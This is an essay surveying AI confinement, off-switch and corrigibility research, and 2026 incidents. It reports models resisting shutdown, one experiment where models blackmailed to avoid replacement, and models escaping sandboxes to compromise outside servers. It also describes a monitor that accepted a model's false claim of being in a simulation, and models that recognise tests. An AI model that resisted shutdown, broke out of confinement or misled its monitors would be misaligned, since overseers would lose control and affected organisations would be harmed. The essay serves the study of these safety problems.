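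*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) released figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki argues that this simple skill of prediction is the source of the intelligence that later training methods put to use.

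Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed results for 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on its own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

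A feedback loop might produce a sudden bend like this, but so would a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around the start of 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart.

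On this account, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up and is weak evidence of what AI contributed. The curve should flatten once the backlog is gone. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

The bend may also partly be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, that the test set was small and that Ord suspected a problem with the shape of the graph, but he doubts that this explains the result. Broader capability scores show no matching bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output,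 which a test of raw prediction would miss.

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that, at a given loss, the capability scores of reasoning models with public weights still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best public models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. So the loss curve could bend sharply while overall progress changed much less. It could also stay flat while models got much better, as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

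In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but makes the same point about reinforcement learning. With curves from two companies, outsiders can at least start to check whether a bend reflects one company's troubles or something more general.

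### What would settle the question

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research, and more research has to produce more capable AI. He thinks METR's assessment shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger.

The assessment gives Davidson less evidence about the second link, which depends on computing power. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps. But this doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computers would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though without much confidence. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but that "it could still go either way".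 This seems about right, since Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied, and it is harder to predict what will happen when that growth stops.

A developer could test this directly by giving AI agents a fixed set of computers and recording how many hours of work, adjusted for quality, they needed for each successive doubling of efficiency. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, r would be about 1.7, and the loop would accelerate. If each took 2.5 times as much, r would be about 0.76, and the loop would slow down. The developer would need several doublings to get a reliable figure and would have to check that the improved methods also worked in full-sized models.

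Without such an experiment, companies could still publish better records. Davidson wants them to release data on how much their new algorithms help at different scales. Ord wants regulators to consider requiring reports of generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If training runs keep getting shorter, a fast loop becomes more plausible. If they still take several months despite large gains in efficiency, they are probably close to Ord's floor.

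METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete. This measure could rise to infinity without an intelligence explosion, because a model that never failed at METR's kind of task would have no upper limit on that scale. Such a model might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at original work. Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure. Ord notes that the usual models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that even unlimited labour might fail at tasks where nobody can readily check the answer.

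No measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, since returns may later rise or fall. Ord shows that growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would not lead to a singularity even if the pattern continued indefinitely, though it would be alarming. For people trying to keep control of AI, the next five or ten doublings matter far more than the eventual shape of the curve, and they could learn quite a lot about those doublings by measuring r.

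## Can people confine a system smarter than they are?

If AI research keeps accelerating, developers will have to test each new system before they know how far to trust it. The obvious way to do this safely is confinement, also known as boxing. Bostrom doubted that confinement would hold, and other writers argue that nobody could confine a superintelligence even in principle. Their arguments differ a lot in strength, and the one with a mathematical proof is the least informative about real systems.

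### A prisoner with more time to think

Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, three years of your planning would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time.

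Vinge's imagined prisoner has an ordinary mind that runs very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, and he thought it would escape. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. A mind that far above ours would be harder to confine than the fast prisoner, because it might find a way out that no human guard could have imagined.

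Speed gives a confined AI more time to think, but no more information about its guard. Suppose the AI thinks a million times faster than a guard who needs ten seconds to read each message and reply. Each reply would take almost four months from the AI's perspective. A hundred exchanges would take 17 minutes for the guard and 32 years for the AI. The AI could prepare each message with extraordinary care, but it would still have only a hundred chances to learn how the guard reacts.

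Real prisons also hold plenty of people more intelligent than their guards. Locks work on clever people too, and guards don't normally ask prisoners for advice and then act on it. The masters in Vinge's thought experiment do, because they want the prisoner's help. His argument is therefore less about the walls than about the data link, which the masters could always cut.

### Useful systems leak

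In *The Singularity*, Chalmers considered creating AI inside a virtual world from which nothing could leak out, and releasing only the systems that turned out to be benign. He called this ideal a leakproof singularity and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. A system that leaked nothing would be as useless as MIRI's buried superintelligence, because people have to observe a system to benefit from it, and whatever they observe can influence them.

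Chalmers still thought imperfect confinement was worth having, and he worried especially about information reaching the system from outside. A system that knows nothing about people will find it hard to manipulate them, so he advised against talking to it or building in human language and knowledge. Even then, it might work out something about its makers from the way they had designed its world. Today's developers do almost the opposite. They train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including a great deal about persuasion and deceit, and then let millions of people talk to them. Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade people to release it by playing the AI in typed conversations with volunteer gatekeepers. Some let him out and others refused, but he kept the conversations secret.

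In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy restated Chalmers's ideal as a computer security problem. He defined a confined AI as one that cannot exchange information with the outside world through any legitimate or covert channel unless its keepers authorise the exchange. He adapted this definition from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 work on ordinary programs that handle secrets. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as a prison's water pipes when inmates tap on them to send messages. Designers can list the legitimate channels, but they can never be sure they have found all the covert ones.

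Yampolskiy also wanted to limit how much information the AI could send through the legitimate channel. In the strictest version, people would ask only questions they could eventually have answered themselves, and the AI would pick from a list of possible answers. If each question has four possible answers, a reply carries two bits of information, and a thousand replies carry about as much as 250 characters of plain text, which is too little for any AI to send out a copy of itself.

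The amount of information is a poor measure of danger, though. A single yes could be disastrous if the question was whether a new reactor is safe to switch on. People could check every answer, but that would use up much of the time the AI saved. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm from a singularity while people got some benefit from the system, which is much easier to defend than a claim of permanent confinement. A delay would be very useful if people used it to learn how to check an AI's motives, as Carlsmith hopes they would.

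### The proof from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that fundamental limits on computing rule out confinement. They assume that the people guarding the system have a perfect set of control strategies written in a precise programming language, but those people would still have to know which programs to stop.

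The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve this unsolvable problem:

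1. Suppose that there is a test which takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that runs in isolation, so that running it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes.
5. Applying the test for harm to the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
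6. Since T could be any program at all, the test would solve the halting problem. No such test can exist.

For example, mathematicians know how to write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. If somebody adds an instruction to launch a missile when the search ends, the program is dangerous if and only if the hypothesis is false. Until November 2026, nobody could have proved that program harmless. Alpöge and Claude's proof now guarantees that the search will never end, so the program will never launch the missile.

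To apply their result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They add that Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, also rules out a general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can often settle a particular case, as the missile program also shows. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to identifying "busy beavers", which are programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop. No general method can do that either, and when they wrote, about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved the last of them and produced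 a computer-checked proof that the record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, cannot be beaten. The next size up is enormously harder, so solving one case doesn't guarantee that people can solve the next.

The theorem rules out a test that allows every harmless program and stops every harmful one. It doesn't prevent guards from running only programs already proved safe. They would then never run a harmful program, but they would also turn away many harmless ones. The drawback, as it was for Chalmers, is lost usefulness.

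Another weakness of the proof is that it doesn't assume the program is smarter than its guards, and it applies even to programs far simpler than any AI. By Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, yet banks routinely use password checkers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a computer with finite memory, which must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, but this doesn't help in practice because even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

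Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same practical safety extends to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do, and they admit that computability theory cannot settle it.

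They also anticipate the reply that engineers could build a superintelligence that people can check. Mathematical checking works only for highly restricted programs, they say, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a good objection to any plan to prove a superintelligence harmless, partly because nobody knows how to write "harmless" as a mathematical condition. But engineers could try to verify the box that confines the system instead of the system itself. The box has a narrow job, and its designers can keep it simple enough to check.

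### Verifying the box

Formal verification means proving that a program has some stated property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. It used to be extremely slow, and the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic did this work with a partner called Theorem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a mathematical proof takes much the same skill as verifying software.

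Proofs that are easy to produce matter because one flaw can be enough to let a system out. Suppose a box has 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound. If flaws occur independently, the chance that every part is sound is only 37 per cent. If verification raised each part's chance to 99.999 per cent, the chance for the whole box would be 99 per cent.

A proof guarantees only the specific claim that was proved. One result from the project with Theorem shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multi-threaded programs, and it doesn't show that the library produces correct results. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works as specified and that somebody has set the system up properly, and no proof covers the people guarding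 the system, who might let it out themselves.

Relying on an AI for proofs about a box meant to hold an AI is safer than it may seem, because a separate and fairly simple program checks every step and would probably catch a false proof. The greater risk is a correct proof of the wrong statement. People would still have to read each statement closely enough to notice if it was slightly weaker than they needed.

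### Doors that people left open

Developers already confine AI agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In 2026, several of these sandboxes failed for different reasons.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, spanning seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident took place in January. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

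In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so the model had no barrier to get past. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

These cases show a good deal about the models' judgement and the people running the tests, but almost nothing about whether a well-built box could hold a system smarter than people. Still, a superintelligence would benefit from the same carelessness. Even a fully verified box fails if somebody connects it to the wrong network, and in the Claude cases nobody noticed the open connection for months.

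Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. In the 2026 evidence, this comes closest to a confined system persuading its overseer to let it act, although Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight.

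### A box that failed

The OpenAI incident of July 2026, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", is much better evidence about confinement because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) draws the same contrast between Claude models that used an open path and OpenAI models that broke out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls designed to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI.

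People contributed to this failure too. An OpenAI team had observed some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant it was. In effect, one of Bostrom's tripwires had gone off weeks before the worst of the damage, and OpenAI did not understand the warning in time.

The incident also undermines the assumption in Vinge's story that the prisoner wants to be free. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and internet access was useful for that. Most of them already had the correct answer but kept going because they believed it would not be enough. The extra effort did not improve their scores. This closely resembles Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips. Confinement may therefore have to work on systems that have no particular wish to escape.

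None of these models was a superintelligence, so the incident shows that a system well below that level can escape a real box. If a box can't hold a weaker system, there is little reason to expect it to hold a stronger one. But OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards, on infrastructure shared by many agents, and a more cautious developer could confine a system far more strictly. The incident shows that one leading company's working standard of isolation was inadequate, not that every possible standard would be. Hugging Face's security team also detected and stopped the intrusion, though defenders might not get that chance against a system that understood their methods better than they did.

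### Less inclined to leave

Newer Claude models do much better in sandbox tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models still reach beyond a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple precautions, such as telling the model the rules, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 per cent. The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its test environment, an incident the company rated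 as low severity.

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is unlikely to come from a lack of skill. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so it is probably at least as able as Mythos 5 to escape a weak sandbox. It mostly refrains from using what it finds there. The improvement is therefore an example of motivation selection, even though the test involves a sandbox. This is good news for people using these models today, but much less reassuring about a superintelligence. People would most need confinement if a superintelligence had bad goals, and then it would have no such restraint.

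The models may also behave better because they treat the situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low escape rate in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test.

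## Would an advanced AI let itself be switched off?

If confinement fails, people will want to turn the system off. Fitting an off switch is easy, but it is hard to ensure that an advanced AI won't interfere with it, and a law requiring a kill switch could not guarantee that.

Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that whether a game-playing AI shuts down depends only on what people want. With an agent that understands its situation and can interfere with the switch, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. It might disable the switch or talk its operators out of using it.

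According to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for the kind of AI people would want, one that lets its operators correct it and shut it down. A corrigible AI doesn't deceive or manipulate them, it repairs its safety mechanisms or reports that they have broken, and it builds only corrigible systems. Soares and his co-authors wanted an AI with no incentive to resist, because one with that incentive might find a way around any penalty or barrier. They argued that if a toaster burns the bread, nobody should add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They were criticising penalties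 for deception, but the same objection applies to most capability control.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues turned the coffee argument into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

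Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20.

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it would hurt her. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action, for an average loss of 0.9 × 10 × *e* = 9*e*, and sometimes allows a bad one, for an average loss of 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 2*e*. Deferring is then worth 9 − 11*e*, which is more than 7 only if *e* is below about 0.18. A robot that expects her to be wrong a fifth of the time should therefore bypass her.

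Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − *e*), so deferring is worse unless the human never errs, in which case the two are equal. A robot certain of its goal therefore never has a positive reason to defer, however reliable the human is. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

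Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so it would have a reason to keep the switch working.

A robot has less reason to defer as it learns and becomes more certain. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than 2 per cent of the time. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is confident and wrong.

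Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers have misdescribed what the machine is uncertain about. They imagine an AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and experiment to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about her wishes in some other way might disable the switch first, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern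 of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. This makes the game easier to analyse, but designers would still have to build a robot with the right uncertainty.

### Interruptions during training

A machine can also learn to avoid its off switch by trial and error, without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Suppose a fetched box earns a reward of 1 and a sorted box 0.6. If rain ruins half the trips, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended this, but it happens because the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

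Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent learns this depends on how it updates its estimates of what each action is worth. For example, a move might take a robot to a spot where its best next action is worth 10, but where its operators step in half the time and make it do something worth 2.

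Q-learning, a standard method, values the first move by the best action available next, even if the robot takes a different one. It records 10, so the interruptions don't affect the result. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes. It records an average of 6, so the robot may start to avoid the spot. Sarsa therefore doesn't qualify, but a small change fixes this. After an interruption, the update uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

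The proofs also cover an idealised agent, far beyond any real computer, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning, and only if the agent explores enough. The stop command must therefore sometimes fail during training, though less and less often, which is a drawback in a safety device. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use methods of this kind to train language models with rewards.

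### Making an AI indifferent

Designers could change what a system values instead of how it learns. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard ready to press a detonator and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would stop the guard first, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

The obvious method is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the AI has a reason to prevent the press. If it is too large, the AI has a reason to cause one, perhaps by behaving so badly that people panic. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a reward that adjusts itself:

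- If nobody presses the button, the AI gets *N*, the value of its ordinary work.
- If somebody does, it gets *S* + *f*, where *S* is the value of shutting down properly.
- The correction *f* is the expected value of *N* without a press, minus the expected value of *S* with one.

If the AI expects a utility of 100 from working and 60 from shutting down, the correction adds 40 to the utility of shutting down. The AI then expects 100 either way, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds that the shutdown button is pressed, and it shuts down if someone presses it.

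The flaw is that the AI won't give up anything to keep the switch working either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the stop button means giving up one unit of ordinary work.

| Design | Ordinary work | Value of shutdown | Correction | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop on command | 99 | 60 | +39 | 99 |
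| Machines keep going | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The second design makes shutdown a disaster, but the correction fully compensates the AI for it. So the AI prefers the machines that nobody can stop, because they save it one unit.

The correction can also make the AI press its own shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the correction gives the AI 10 after tails too. It now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm. Soares and his co-authors think a different way of calculating the correction might fix this second fault. The first seems harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the AI for whatever happens at shutdown.

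### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked whether these failures come from particular designs or have a more general cause. He proved three theorems about agents that meet fairly innocuous-seeming conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead.

According to the first, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which it prefers. An agent is therefore safe only if it has no preference either way.

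The second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal, it can be neutral between the two lives in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

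The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control its shutdown button later. Tampering with the button takes time and effort, which might deter a less patient agent, but people want patient agents for long projects.

### An agent that doesn't compare long lives with short ones

Designers can use the theorems to see which conditions they might drop. Thornley suggests dropping completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. People often can't. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician might remain torn if the doctor's salary rose by a pound, whereas someone exactly indifferent would now choose medicine. Thornley wants agents to have the same kind of gap in their preferences between lives of different lengths. His fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four within a short life, and within a long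 one, but would have no preference between any short life and any long one, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer life.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried to train such agents. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could delay their own shutdown. Training rewarded them for choosing early and late shutdown equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible in either case. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

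Thorstad objects that being neutral about when they are shut down makes agents worse at their job. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or 100 if it delays. An ordinary agent delays and gets 100, while a neutral one picks at random and averages 50.5. The loss grows with the reward for delaying. This is a serious drawback for any task that requires an agent to keep itself running, but it is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that would reliably delay shutdown for 100 coins also has a reason to resist it.

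Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks we can't learn that from Thornley's theorems. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that generally prefers to stay on might change its mind when people ask it to stop, because the request warns it of danger or because it cares what they want. The off-switch game works the same way. Thornley worries that developers may fail to make agents care enough. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what we want and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

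In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it ever escaped control. Such an AI might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Russell's approach with Thornley's, treating shutdown as part of a game in which the AI tries to satisfy human preferences it doesn't fully know.

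### Do language models comply?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known experiment in full in 2026. Thirteen language models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When instructed to allow shutdown, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 resisted 0 and 2 per cent of the time respectively, but xAI's Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

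In a later test, models could check who was asking them to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 trials on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of trials, depending on the type of work. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine.

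The table shows results for one set of tasks. In the last column, the request was fake and hidden in a file or other data the model was reading, so the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | Didn't stop, could verify request | Didn't stop, couldn't verify | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
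| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify the source of a request to stop, those that were best at obeying real requests were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of trials when it couldn't check the source, and in none when it could.

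These results are fairly reassuring about today's leading models, but the trials tested only whether a model obeys a request once it has been made. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions?

Models that resist shutdown may simply be trying to finish the task they were given. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a version of the maths experiment, counting even a moment's delay as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed shutdown in 7 per cent of trials under the original instructions, and in 84 per cent when told in advance to allow it. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also always complied when told that its operators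 would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and when the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

The model's written reasoning supports this explanation, since it often included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Someone in an escape room might similarly ignore a voice saying that the game is about to end.

Critics replied in the comments that finishing the task is the motive Omohundro and Bostrom warned about. One commenter argued that developers can't write instructions against every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. Nanda answered that a goal people assign, and can override with a sentence, is much less frightening than one a model keeps across tasks. His answer is reasonable for present models, but it depends on future models continuing to put obedience above the task.

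Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed someone to avoid replacement, even though they had no assigned goal and the new model would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected that a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up caused this behaviour.

So there are three possible explanations, which predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Confused by instructions | Determined to finish the task | Values its own survival |
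|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Complies | May resist | May resist |
| Task is already finished | Complies | Complies | May resist |
| A successor would do the task better | May resist if instructions conflict | Complies | May resist |

The DeepMind results fit the first column best, since the models complied in the first two situations. But the models could still have a weak wish to survive that obedience outweighs. Researchers could test for one by leaving shutdown out of the instructions and having a model choose between staying on and getting a better result for its user. If the model repeatedly accepted worse results to stay on, across many unrelated tasks, its behavior would be hard to explain by confusion or devotion to the task. Researchers could also repeat the test on models trained to have goals of their own, since almost all the existing evidence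 concerns goals that people gave models in prompts.

The model would have to believe the choice was real. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. Transcripts built from standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher, while those built from real developers' conversations scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use.

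## Would competition and politics let limits stand?

Even if developers built a box that contained an AI, or an off switch that it did not tamper with, they would have to accept slower work and a less useful product, while their competitors might not. Vinge expected competition to favour machines without safety rules. Twenty years later, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere expressed that worry in a simple game-theory model.

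### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

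If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and both choose complete safety, they score 0.2 and 0, so the better team wins and nothing goes wrong. But the weaker team can get ahead by cutting its safety to 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.3. The leader must then cut its own safety below 0.9 to win, accepting a risk of more than 10 per cent. Both teams can then cut safety further.

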